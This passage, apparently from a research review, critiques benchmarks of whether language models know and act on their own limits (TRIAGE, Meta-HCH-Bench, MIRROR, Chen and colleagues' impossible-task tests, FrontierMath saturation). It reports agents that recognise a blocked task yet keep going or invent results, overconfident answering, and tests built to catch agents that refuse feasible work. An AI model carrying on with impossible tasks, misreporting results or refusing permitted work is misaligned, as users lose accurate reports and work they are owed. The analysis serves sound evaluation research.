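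Deciding whether to continue also uses tokens, which the formula leaves out. In a small experiment with three models and two AIME pools each, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta let the models revise their plans after every problem. The revisions used between 1.1 and 4.7 times as many tokens as solving the problems. Kimi's and GLM's average scores improved, while Gemini's fell from 7.5 points to 6. TRIAGE doesn't count planning tokens against the budget, so these scores overstate what an agent would gain if they counted. The comparison is also inexact, because the revised plans used new attempts and the original plans used recorded ones.

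### Meta-HCH-Bench and the forced extra turn

Masson and Hill designed a benchmark that directly tests the decision to stop. Their contest team was called Voicetree, which is also the name of Masson's software for running many AI agents. Product Hunt's *Voicetree* describes a visual workspace in which agents can start their own subagents. The designers therefore have a practical interest in how agents divide work, and perhaps a commercial interest in showing that it matters.

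The problems are optimisation problems that a program generates and an ordinary solver checks. For example, if the shortest possible delivery route is 100 km and a model finds one of 112 km, its answer is 12% worse than the best. Such problems suit a test of stopping because a model can have a good answer that more work might still improve. The program can also generate new problems that no model has seen in training.

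The model has up to 30 minutes, and its score is

100 − (gap from the best answer, in %) − 0.01 × (seconds used)

The score drops by one point for every 100 seconds used. A perfect answer that takes the full 30 minutes therefore loses 18 points and scores 82, the same as an immediate answer with a gap of 18%.

The formula scores splitting and stopping on the same scale. Suppose a direct attempt takes 100 seconds and leaves a gap of 15%, while splitting the problem into parts takes 500 seconds and leaves a gap of 9%. The direct attempt scores 84 and the split scores 86. If the penalty for time were doubled, the direct attempt would score 83 and the split 81. Whether a model is right to split a problem can therefore depend on how heavily time is penalized.

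Models also make forecasts, including a probability of success for each subtask, which the benchmark can compare with their actual results. Masson and Hill report six measures, including the quality of these forecasts. They argue that self-knowledge has several dimensions and that a single total would hide them.

The most original part of Meta-HCH-Bench's design is that it makes a model take one more turn after it decides to stop, and scores the result. Normally an evaluator can't tell whether stopping was right, because nobody sees what would have happened if the model had continued. Suppose a model stops with a gap of 12%, and in the forced turn it reduces the gap to 9% in 200 seconds. It gains 3 points for the better answer and loses 2 for the time. The net gain is 1 point, so stopping was wrong.

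Masson and Hill's written formula for this comparison appears to subtract the penalty for extra time twice, because the score after the forced turn already includes it. In the example, the second subtraction would turn the gain of 1 point into a loss of 1 point, and the benchmark would count the decision to stop as right. If the program follows the formula, stopping counts as a mistake only when an extra turn would improve the answer by more than 2 points per 100 seconds, instead of more than 1. Stopping is then wrongly counted as right whenever the improvement falls between those two thresholds, which makes models that stop early look better than they should.

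A single forced turn may also go well or badly by luck, and it can't reveal an improvement that would have taken two turns. Researchers could reduce the first problem by restarting the model several times from the point where it stopped and averaging the results, and the second by letting some of these runs continue for several turns. Both would make the benchmark considerably more expensive to run. A model that has stopped on its own may also work less effectively when told to continue, for example by rechecking its answer instead of trying to improve it.

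Measuring use of the budget in seconds creates another difficulty, since the time an answer takes depends partly on how busy the provider's computers are. Two models that make equally good decisions could get different scores because one ran on slower hardware. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's results suggest that models also judge elapsed time badly unless they can read a clock, so a model that stops at the wrong point may have misjudged the time rather than its chance of improving the answer. TRIAGE uses tokens, which avoid at least the first of these problems.

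### What the contest results can support

Masson and Hill tested six models and measured the skill of each model's forecasts against a simple reference forecast. The best model scored +0.53, meaning its forecasts had about half the squared error of the reference, and the worst scored −3.17, meaning its forecasts had more than four times as much.

The lowest score isn't hard to get, although it looks absurd. If the reference is the base rate, a model that always forecasts a 90% chance of success and succeeds 20% of the time has a skill of about −3.1. So does one that always forecasts 10% and succeeds 80% of the time. The score alone can't distinguish the overconfident model from the underconfident one, although a user would want to treat them in opposite ways.

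The sample is small, which affects skill scores more than most measures. Suppose a model forecasts a 60% chance of success on each of ten problems. Its skill is −0.25 if it solves eight and −1 if it solves nine. The extra success slightly reduces the forecasts' squared error, from 0.20 to 0.18, but skill drops because the reference's error falls much further, from 0.16 to 0.09. The gap between the best and worst models is wide enough that some real difference is likely, but the order of the models in between could easily change with a new set of problems.

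The benchmark provides even less evidence about stopping. The models averaged 1.3 working turns per problem, so if every run had at least one turn, at least 70% of runs ended after the first. Those runs contain no example of a model looking at an intermediate result and choosing to go on, and little evidence about whether models know how to divide work over several turns. The forced turn provides a comparison for these runs, but it always tests the same decision, whether to stop after one attempt.

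A model may also be right to stop without judging anything. If its first answer is already the best possible, or if it is too weak to improve on that answer, it can only lose points by continuing, so a policy of always stopping after one turn would get full marks. Only problems on which the model sometimes improves and sometimes doesn't can test its judgement, and these differ between models. Masson and Hill claim that their measure separates self-knowledge from ability by construction, but this claim is too strong, because a very strong or very weak model could pass by always stopping. It would be fairer to compare each model's score with the scores it would have got by always stopping after the first turn and by always continuing.

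Their main conclusion, that families of models specialise in different kinds of self-knowledge, rests on two models from each of three families. If there were no real differences between the models and their order on each of the six measures was random, the top two places on any one measure would go to the same family one time in five, because only one of the five other models is from the leader's family. If the measures were also independent, this would happen on at least one of the six about 74% of the time. Patterns that look like a family's speciality are therefore likely to appear by chance.

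Some of the six measures are also unfinished, so the comparison between dimensions is incomplete. To support a claim about model families, the researchers would need to test several more models from each and find the same specialities on a second set of problems. The claim is plausible because developers train their models differently. TRIAGE gives a clearer example of a model having one kind of self-knowledge without another, since Kimi ordered coding problems well but was bad at estimating the resources they would need.

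Masson and Hill's benchmark could also misjudge models because it uses Gemini Flash, a small Google model, to extract the answers from their replies. The solver checks answers exactly, but it only checks what Gemini Flash extracted. If Gemini Flash drops one stop from a delivery route, a good solution is scored as invalid and a correct forecast as wrong. Such errors can matter, since Cacioli's faulty answer checker changed the ranking of his models. Requiring replies in a fixed format that a program can read could avoid most of them, and checking a sample of each model's replies by hand would show whether Gemini Flash extracts answers less reliably from some models' replies than from others'.

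## Do models act on what they know about themselves?

An agent that attempts a task it should have declined may have misjudged its chances, or it may have judged them correctly and gone ahead anyway. Suppose a right answer earns a dollar, a wrong one loses a dollar, and the agent has a 30% chance of being right, so answering loses 40 cents on average. If the agent estimates its chance at 80%, answering is a sensible decision based on a bad estimate, which is a failure of monitoring. If it estimates its chance at 30% and answers anyway, the failure is one of control.

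An overconfident agent and an agent that ignores its own forecasts give the user the same wrong answers, but the remedies differ. Better forecasts would help only the overconfident agent. The other needs training to act on its forecasts or an outside program to decide for it.

Barkan and colleagues concluded that models make roughly rational decisions based on inflated forecasts, which implies that the problem is in monitoring. In several studies from 2026, researchers instead attributed the problem to control and described a "knowing–doing gap".

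### Taking the decision away from the model

One of the strongest claims that models act poorly on what they know about themselves comes from the MIRROR benchmark. Wang first measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight domains and called a domain weak for a model if the model scored below its own median there. The models then did tasks with two parts, each from a different domain, and could answer each part themselves, use a tool or pass it on. The confident failure rate is the share of weak-domain parts that the model answered itself and got wrong.

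| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No extra information | 0.600 |
| Model sees its own scores by domain | 0.605 |
| Model sees its scores and an instruction on how to act | 0.514 |
| Outside program routes weak-domain parts away | 0.143 |

Wang concludes that only an outside constraint is effective and that better self-knowledge is not the way to make agents safer. But adding the instruction also made a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.0004).

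Much of the fall to 0.143 follows from the definition. A part that the program routes away can't count as a confident failure, whether or not the model would have answered it correctly. When Wang reanalysed the runs as if the program had routed away every weak-domain part, the rate was exactly zero. A model that refused to do any work would also score zero. The model would not have failed 38.7% of the parts that the program routed away.

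The size of the drop is also uncertain. The drop from 0.600 to 0.143 is 76%, but it was about 60% in each of the two settings in which the program operated, and between 53% and 61% under three definitions of a weak domain.

Counting how many parts end up with a right answer, whoever supplies it, is more informative. In one of Wang's estimates, the people or tools that receive the passed-on parts get half of them right, close to the rate in a sample of 540 parts. Overall success then rises from 37% to 47%. But the program passes on about half of all parts, and passing on a random half would have raised success to about 44%, so choosing the weak domains adds only about four points.

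The 11 models for which Wang reports how much work they passed on did respond to the information. They passed on 10% of the parts without information, 15% with their scores and 24% with both their scores and the instruction, while the program passed on 54%. If their other answers stayed the same, the models would have got just over a quarter of the additional parts passed on in each condition right had they answered them, compared with 36% of the parts they originally answered. By this estimate, the models chose about as well as the program but passed on far less. This fits the idea of poor control, although the models were using scores that Wang had given them.

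There is less evidence that the models had useful knowledge of their own. Wang also tested a rule that passes on the parts a model is least confident about, up to the same share of the work (about 48%). This reduced confident failures in weak domains by about 50%, hardly more than passing on parts at random would. If the models' confidence had clearly separated right from wrong answers, the reduction would have been much larger. The result suggests that monitoring was poor as well.

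Wang's index of the gap between knowing and doing doesn't settle the matter:

index = accuracy gap − (1 − confident failure rate)

The accuracy gap is the difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and its accuracy when it answers normally. It mainly measures how much the question format affects the answers, though Wang treats a larger gap as a sign of self-knowledge. A model that knew its limits perfectly would have a gap of zero if it were equally accurate in both formats.

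### Better ratings without better decisions

If control is the problem, improving a model's self-assessment may not change its decisions. Before testing this, *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to rate their own answers in several ways, including how much effort the task took and how able they were to do it. These ratings usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On average, the best rating for each model had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence, though choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the advantage.

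They then gave six models hard questions and allowed them to decline. In some conditions, the model first had to reflect on its confidence, the effort needed, its ability or all three. The table shows the percentage of right answers among the questions that each model answered:

| | Declining not allowed | No reflection | Reflection on effort | Reflection on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
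| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

Reflection made Claude's and DeepSeek's answers more reliable but barely changed Gemini's. It did make Gemini's ratings before the task more informative. Even after reflecting on effort, Gemini declined only about 4% of the questions it would have got wrong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that Gemini and the open models had meaningful estimates but failed to act on them.

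Another possible explanation is that Gemini ranked the questions well but was too confident about all of them, like model C in the earlier example with ten tasks. If it rated even the questions it was least sure of as likely successes, then answering them was consistent with its estimates, and the fault lay in monitoring. Comparing how high its ratings were with what it then decided would help to separate the two explanations.

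The study's main score for declining, F1, doesn't help answer this question. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and Claude's rose from 0.32 to 0.59 when it reflected on effort. But Claude would have got 72% of the questions wrong, so declining every question would have scored 0.84. The score therefore mostly rewards declining more often.

*MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) claims to separate control from a related ability, evaluation, which it defines as assessing the quality of reasoning. Its control score measures how well a model adjusts its approach and resists unjustified pressure. Each of 35 models analysed 130 problems, such as medical diagnoses and code reviews, most of which had no single right answer. Each model then revised its analysis using a checklist, and again after seeing the opinions of eight other models. Other language models judged the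 results.

Abtahi and colleagues conclude that evaluation improves with scale but control does not. Their own scores for OpenAI's models don't support this:

| | Evaluation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 |

Both scores rise by about 20 points. In Google's Gemma family, both rise steeply up to the 27-billion-parameter model and then fall in the next generation. Across all the models, scores for the four abilities that the judges rated correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.94, so they may largely reflect how well a model writes.

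They also report that evaluation was every model's weakest ability after they adjusted for the model's overall level. The adjustment subtracts the same amount from all of a model's scores on a problem, which shouldn't change their order. But in the unadjusted table, five of the 35 models score lower on some other ability than on evaluation.

In a MEDLEY-BENCH test, five models revised 37% of their claims without the checklist and 96% with it. Models may therefore reconsider too little unless someone asks them to, but revising nearly every claim isn't selective.

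### Does confidence cause a model to decline?

Studies that compare ratings with decisions can't show that one causes the other. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to establish this at Google DeepMind in four phases:

1. Models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to decline. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probability it gave to its chosen option, and also asked it for a rating in words.
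2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, declining.
3. The researchers changed the activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, to raise or lower its confidence.
4. They told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions. Its confidence from the first phase predicted which questions it would decline far better than their difficulty or wording did. When its confidence was about 77%, it was as likely to answer as to decline.

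This shows that GPT-4o's decisions about when to answer were related to its confidence, but they made poor use of it. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and only 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. On a separate set of questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If that figure also held here, a program that answered the same number of questions, but chose those with the highest confidence, would have been right about 94% of the time. This estimate also assumes that confidence in right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width.

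This gap of about 25 points is better evidence of poor control than MIRROR provides, although Kumaran and colleagues emphasise that models do use their confidence. Part of the gap may come from the prompt, which falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option. The model may also be unable to use everything an outside program can calculate from its probabilities.

Gemma's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.62, and predictions of correctness from its activations just before it answered did no better, at 0.59. Even perfect control would have made its answers only slightly more reliable. The main limit therefore seems to have been monitoring for Gemma and control for GPT-4o.

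The third phase tested causation directly. The researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to declining and 25 on which that preference was weak. The difference between Gemma's average activations on the two sets gave a direction. On 500 other questions, they added this direction to Gemma's activations to raise its confidence, or subtracted it to lower confidence. Gemma normally declined 28% of these questions. The rate fell to 7% with the largest addition and rose to 66.5% with the largest subtraction.

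The effect is large, but the direction doesn't isolate confidence, because the two sets of questions also differed in how likely Gemma was to decline (12% on average in one and 27% in the other). Adding a direction that includes a tendency to decline would make Gemma decline more, whatever happened to its confidence in the answers. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of this shift subtracts the change in the probability of declining. Since Gemma always picked the most probable option, the measure is nearly the same as the decision it is supposed to explain. A direction taken from the first phase, when Gemma couldn't decline, would be a cleaner test.

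In the fourth phase, the models declined more as the threshold rose, but they didn't apply it exactly. At a threshold of 46%, GPT-4o should have answered every question on which it was 80% confident, but it declined about half of them. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that made it decline every question at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions in the second phase. The conclusion that models act on their confidence therefore applies to models and prompts that the researchers chose partly because they produced enough declined questions to analyse.

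The models' ratings in words add some support for the monitoring explanation. They were worse than the calculated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they helped predict when each of the four models would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the calculated confidence. The models' decisions may therefore depend partly on a less accurate self-assessment.

The models in this design gave their confidence and made their decisions in separate sessions, so they couldn't adjust one to match the other, as they could in the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues. The Delegate Game, described earlier, doesn't use stated confidence, but its weak correlations could mean that models don't know which questions they can answer, or that they know but don't use that knowledge.

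### Recognising that a task can't be done

Agents sometimes discover that a task is impossible and carry on with it. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, October 2026) measures how often this happens. The researchers changed some existing computer and customer-service tasks so that an agent couldn't properly complete them. One altered task asks the agent to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. The researchers kept the unaltered tasks in the test to catch agents that refuse too readily.

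On 64 blocked computer tasks, an agent based on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 but responded correctly in 26. A correct response meant inventing nothing, formally abandoning the task and giving the right reason. The 44-percentage-point gap can therefore include runs where the agent described the problem honestly but didn't formally abandon the task. Chen and colleagues call the gap descriptive and make no causal claim. In another run of the same 64 tasks, before any attempt to improve the agent, the gap was 22 points.

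They then used an automated search to improve the agent's harness (the prompts and software around the model) without retraining the model. The share of correct responses on the blocked computer tasks rose from 45% to 94%, so at least on these tasks the model could act on what it recognised. However, the search had used the same tasks to choose the best harness.

In the customer-service tasks, such gains carried over poorly to new tasks. A search that rewarded only correct responses to blocked tasks raised the score from 42% to 61% on the tasks it used. On 32 new blocked tasks, the agent still responded correctly to only eight, and the number of new feasible tasks it solved fell from 19 to nine out of 32. With a separate search that also rewarded solving feasible tasks, the agent still solved 19 of the feasible tasks and responded correctly to ten of the blocked ones, an improvement too small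 to rule out chance.

The customer-service agents also show that agents with similar judgement can behave very differently. When the researchers asked the agents from the two searches how likely each new task was to be feasible, their answers had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.83. Both agents used the same model, but one solved 28% of the feasible tasks and the other 59%. The difference seems to come from how the harnesses made the model use its judgement. However, the researchers asked for these probabilities separately, so the agents may have judged the tasks differently while working on them.

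These tests don't quite measure self-knowledge, because a blocked task, like an unanswerable question, is impossible for every agent. An agent could pass them and still attempt feasible tasks that are far too hard for it.

### How people compare

People also fail to act on what they know, so a gap between monitoring and control isn't unique to language models. *MetaLoop*, by Petrova, Burden and Wynne, tested 12 models and 460 people on seven tasks that cover judging one's own uncertainty, acting on it and learning from feedback.

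They report that most models gave usable signals of confidence but didn't act on them appropriately. Only one of the 12 models combined good calibration with rational betting. People showed a gap too, but they were averse to losses, whereas the models were overconfident. People were clearly better than the models only at noticing when a question needed clarification.

One of these faults is in control and the other is in monitoring. A person who correctly believes a bet has a 60% chance of winning, but turns it down at even odds because losing would hurt, has good monitoring and cautious control. A model that takes a bet with a 40% chance because it believes the chance is 80% has bad monitoring, though its control may be sound. If overconfidence explains most of the models' bad bets, then much of what Petrova and colleagues call a gap between monitoring and control could be a failure of monitoring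 alone. Their published summary gives no scores, so we can't tell how much.

MIRROR also included a small trial of 20 people, none of whom had a confident failure. They answered nearly all of the earlier questions correctly, so they may have had few failures to avoid. A useful comparison would need questions that people and models get wrong equally often.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

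An evaluator could tell the explanations apart by comparing a model's decisions with those a simple program would make from the model's own forecasts. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 20% chance on each of another 50. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining earns nothing.

Two models of equal ability both answer everything, so both earn about zero. In separate sessions, the overconfident model forecasts 0.9 for the easier questions and 0.6 for the harder ones. The heedless model correctly forecasts 0.8 and 0.2. The program answers whenever the forecast is above 0.5:

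| Average points earned | Overconfident model | Heedless model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own decisions | 0 | 0 |
| Program using the model's forecasts | 0 | 30 |
| Program using corrected forecasts | 30 | 30 |

The evaluator would work out the correction from a separate set of questions. For the overconfident model, all 30 points come from correcting its forecasts, so the fault is in monitoring. The heedless model's forecasts are good enough to earn those points without correction, so its fault is in control. Most real models would probably lose some points to each fault, and the table would show how many. If the program earned little even with corrected forecasts, the forecasts would not distinguish the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, and better control could not make up for that.

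The evaluator could then test causation by telling the model its corrected chance of success on each question before it decides whether to answer. An overconfident model should start to decline the harder half, while a model that ignores its chance of success would keep answering. A control group would receive the same numbers in shuffled order, because seeing low numbers might make a model more cautious in general. MIRROR's second condition was similar, but it gave each model only an average for a whole domain, which is a poor guide to whether a particular question is easy or hard.

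Kumaran and colleagues already have most of the data for the first part. They recorded each model's confidence on 1,000 questions and its decisions at 11 thresholds. A program could apply the same thresholds to the recorded confidence. Comparing its choices with each model's would show how much that model loses through poor control.

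## Do these benchmarks stay informative as models improve and tasks get harder?

Measuring how well a model judges itself requires tasks that the model sometimes completes and sometimes fails. Models have improved so fast that a fixed set of tasks may soon become too easy for this.

### How quickly tests of success ran out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of about 40 research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best model solved 6.3% of them in July 2025 and that most leading models solved none. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the Astra model scored 98%, solving all but one problem. The Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved,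 and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If the old answer key rejected every right answer to those 19, a perfect model would have scored only about 60%. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise, because the best model in 2025 solved only three problems, which would be about 10% of the 31 that were neither corrected nor removed.

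OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, but the results don't suggest that this gave its models an advantage. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those 28 problems and 50% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also reached 88% on the corrected set.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has run short of long tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in time taken by a skilled person) at which the model succeeds half the time. The larger set of tasks that METR (2026) released in January 2026 already had relatively few that the latest models couldn't do. METR's (2026) progress report for February called the set nearly saturated. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above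 16 hours are unreliable.

The measurement fails because METR fits a curve to the model's success rate at each task length and takes the length where the curve crosses 50% as the model's horizon. Suppose a model solves 80% of the longest tasks, which take eight hours, so its odds of success are 4 to 1. If the odds halve each time the length doubles, the horizon is 32 hours. If they fall to a quarter with each doubling, it is 16 hours. Without longer tasks, the choice between these estimates depends on the shape of the curve. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its statistical model lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

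Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 widely used language benchmarks and judged 29 of them saturated. Older benchmarks were more often saturated, and keeping the questions private made little difference. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the size of gap that chance could produce:

saturation = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

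The count of 29 is probably too high. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error from the square root of the number of questions, so that very large benchmarks don't look unsaturated merely because of their size. This treats a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the top five models on such a test score between 85% and 90%, the real standard error of the gap is about half a point, so the models clearly differ. But the index is still 0.32, which Akhtar and colleagues class as moderate saturation. When they used the real number of questions, more than 80% of the benchmarks moved to a different one of their five classes, although the benchmarks' order changed little.

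They also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models get similar scores well below the maximum, for example when every model scores zero.

### The claim that self-judgement doesn't run out

Masson and Hill claim that Meta-HCH-Bench remains informative even in that case. Three features of its design support the claim. First, the benchmark compares a forecast with the model's own result, so a model that learns to solve a problem must also raise its forecast for that problem to stay accurate.

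The evaluator can also make the problems harder, because a program generates them. When models master delivery routes with 20 stops, the evaluator can ask for 40. It seems difficulty could rise this way without limit.

The third is that models lose points for the time they take. If two models always find the best answer but one takes 100 seconds and the other 300, they score 99 and 97. This advantage shrinks as models get faster, however. At 10 and 20 seconds, the scores are 99.9 and 99.8. The evaluator could deduct a hundred times as many points per second, which would make the scores 90 and 80, but they would no longer be comparable with the old ones.

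### What is left when a model solves nothing

A forecast can be informative about a model's successes only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that always forecasts its overall success rate, *b*, gets a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*). Telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones can improve that score by at most the same amount.

| Base rate | *b*(1 − *b*) | Brier score of "I will fail" on every task |
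|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a model succeeds on 5% of tasks, predicting every result correctly scores only 0.05 better than always predicting failure. When it succeeds on none, always predicting failure is perfectly accurate and requires no knowledge of the tasks.

Other measures become undefined at this point. AUROC compares solved tasks with failed ones, so it needs some of each. The skill score divides by *b*(1 − *b*), which is zero. In TRIAGE, the oracle and the random plans all score zero, so efficiency is undefined too. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta then record an efficiency of 1 for any plan, even one that would spend the whole budget on problems the model can't solve. They exclude these pools from their other measure, the share of the oracle's points that a plan misses.

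Masson and Hill's claim is still partly right. If two models solve nothing and one forecasts a 60% chance of success on every task while the other forecasts 10%, their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.01. A user would be much safer with the second. But the second model may forecast 10% for every task, including ones it can solve. To check, the evaluator has to add tasks that the model can solve, which raises the base rate above zero. Forecasts for subtasks can also remain informative, as long as the model completes some of the subtasks.

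Base rates slightly above zero are a problem too, because there are so few successes. With 210 tasks and a base rate of 2%, a model has about four successes. An AUROC of 0.75 would then have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.47 to 1, so it might reflect no ability to predict success. If the model solved half of the 210 tasks, the interval would be about 0.68 to 0.82.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is already in this range. It contains 68 unsolved problems from a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). The benchmark is a demanding test of mathematics, but it would be a poor test of self-forecasts, because a model that predicted failure on every problem would get a Brier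 score of 0.03, where 0 is perfect. Collecting 50 successes at this rate would require about 1,700 problems and cost up to $510,000, and the website had only 652 open problems.

The same loss occurs near 100%. The table below shows how much room Tier 4 still has for testing self-forecasts by models of different strength. The scores for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and those for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

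| | Version of Tier 4 | Solved | *b*(1 − *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Original | 6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | 75% | 0.19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% | 0.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 98% | 0.02 |

Tier 4 would have been a poor test of self-forecasts in July 2025, a fairly good one later for the models in the middle of the table, and a poor one again by September 2026. Astra's AUROC would depend entirely on its forecast for the one task it failed. A benchmark of self-forecasts on fixed tasks can therefore become uninformative as quickly as the benchmark its tasks come from.

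Tests of planning under a budget stay more informative when models can solve nearly every problem than when they can solve almost none. A model that can solve every problem still has to judge how many tokens each will take, and the models Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested did this badly even in pools made up only of problems they had solved.

### Outcomes with more than two values

Meta-HCH-Bench partly avoids the base-rate limit because its answers vary in quality. On a route problem, every model might miss the best answer, but one might miss it by 5% and another by 30%. An evaluator can therefore ask each model to predict how far its answer will be from the best one.

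This works only while the gaps vary. Suppose a model's gaps on four problems are 5%, 10%, 30% and 35%. A constant forecast of 20% has a mean squared error of 162.5, so a model that can predict which of its answers will be good or bad can do much better. If the problems become so hard that the model uses the same crude method each time, its gaps might be 19%, 20%, 20% and 21%, and the constant forecast's error is only 0.5. If the model can't produce a valid route at all, every outcome is the same and the base rate is again zero.

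Graded answers give the evaluator another way to keep the base rate near a half. The evaluator can find how close to the best answer a model comes on half of a trial set, say within 12%, and then ask for the probability that each new answer will be that close. As models improve, the evaluator can tighten the threshold without changing the problems.

### How far can difficulty rise?

Measuring the gap requires knowing the best answer. Meta-HCH-Bench gets it from an exact solver, so it can only use problems that the solver can finish. If a solver takes one second to find the best route through 24 stops, and each further stop doubles the time, it can handle 29 stops within a limit of 60 seconds per problem. A computer a thousand times as fast would add only ten more. Good solvers do far better on many route problems, but no known exact method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

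A more awkward limit applies to agents that can run programs. If the evaluator's solver can finish a problem in a minute, an agent with access to the same solver can too. The evaluator can take away the agent's tools, but then the test is less like the work people give agents. Otherwise, the evaluator needs problems that are too hard for the solver and another way to score them.

One option is to score answers against bounds on the optimum. Suppose no solver can find the shortest route, but one can prove that it is at least 95 km, and the best route anyone has found is 103 km. A model's route of 114 km is then between 10.7% and 20% longer than the shortest. A benchmark can still rank two models on the same problem, because the shorter route is better whatever the optimum is. But these bounds can't show whether a model was right to forecast an answer within 15% of the best.

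Another is to plant a solution, which means choosing the answer first and building the problem around it. The evaluator might pick a true or false value for each of 1,000 unknowns, then add only constraints that those values satisfy. This guarantees that the problem has a solution, and a program can quickly check any proposed answer, even if a solver would take a long time to find one.

Planting a solution in a problem can leave clues to it. Suppose each constraint names three unknowns, gives each one of two possible values and requires at least one of these values to be right. Of the eight possible combinations of values, the planted solution rules out only the one in which all three are wrong. Across the other seven, each unknown has its planted value four times and the opposite value three times. With enough constraints, a model could recover much of the solution by counting which value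 appears more often for each unknown. In an optimisation problem, the planted answer may also not be the best one unless the construction guarantees it.

The Erdős problems show that a benchmark doesn't need known answers if a computer can check the proofs. Choosing the problems takes human judgement. Bloom picked them for their interest and difficulty, and Epoch AI acknowledges that his approach was highly subjective.

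An evaluator can also make tasks harder without making every part of them harder:

- **Number of parts.** If a model solves 95% of a set of problems, it will get 14 in a row right about 49% of the time, assuming that its errors are independent. A model that solves 99% will do so 87% of the time. Chaining problems thus turns a saturated set into one with a useful base rate, and makes a model's estimate of its small error rate matter.
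- **Treewidth**, the measure of how tangled a problem's constraints are. With 1,000 unknowns that have two options each, an exact method that works through the bags needs about 1,000 × 2^(treewidth + 1) steps. That is two million steps at a treewidth of 10 and about two quadrillion at 40. The evaluator can therefore add many more unknowns without overloading the solver, but can't tangle them much further.
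- **Budget.** TRIAGE sets the budget as a share of the tokens that the model itself used, so a more efficient model gets a smaller budget and still has to choose between problems.

These changes don't all make a task harder in the same way. METR, for instance, doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. A chain of separate problems tests whether a model can estimate its error rate, but not whether it can foresee trouble in a long project where fixing one fault reveals another.

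Difficulty can therefore rise a long way, but tasks test forecasts of success best when the model solves them about half the time, so the evaluator has to use harder tasks as the model improves.

### Self-judgement has a ceiling too

A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration error of zero. Models with errors near zero are hard to tell apart because chance alone produces small errors. Training can bring a model's error much closer to zero, as it did in the experiment with the simulated household.

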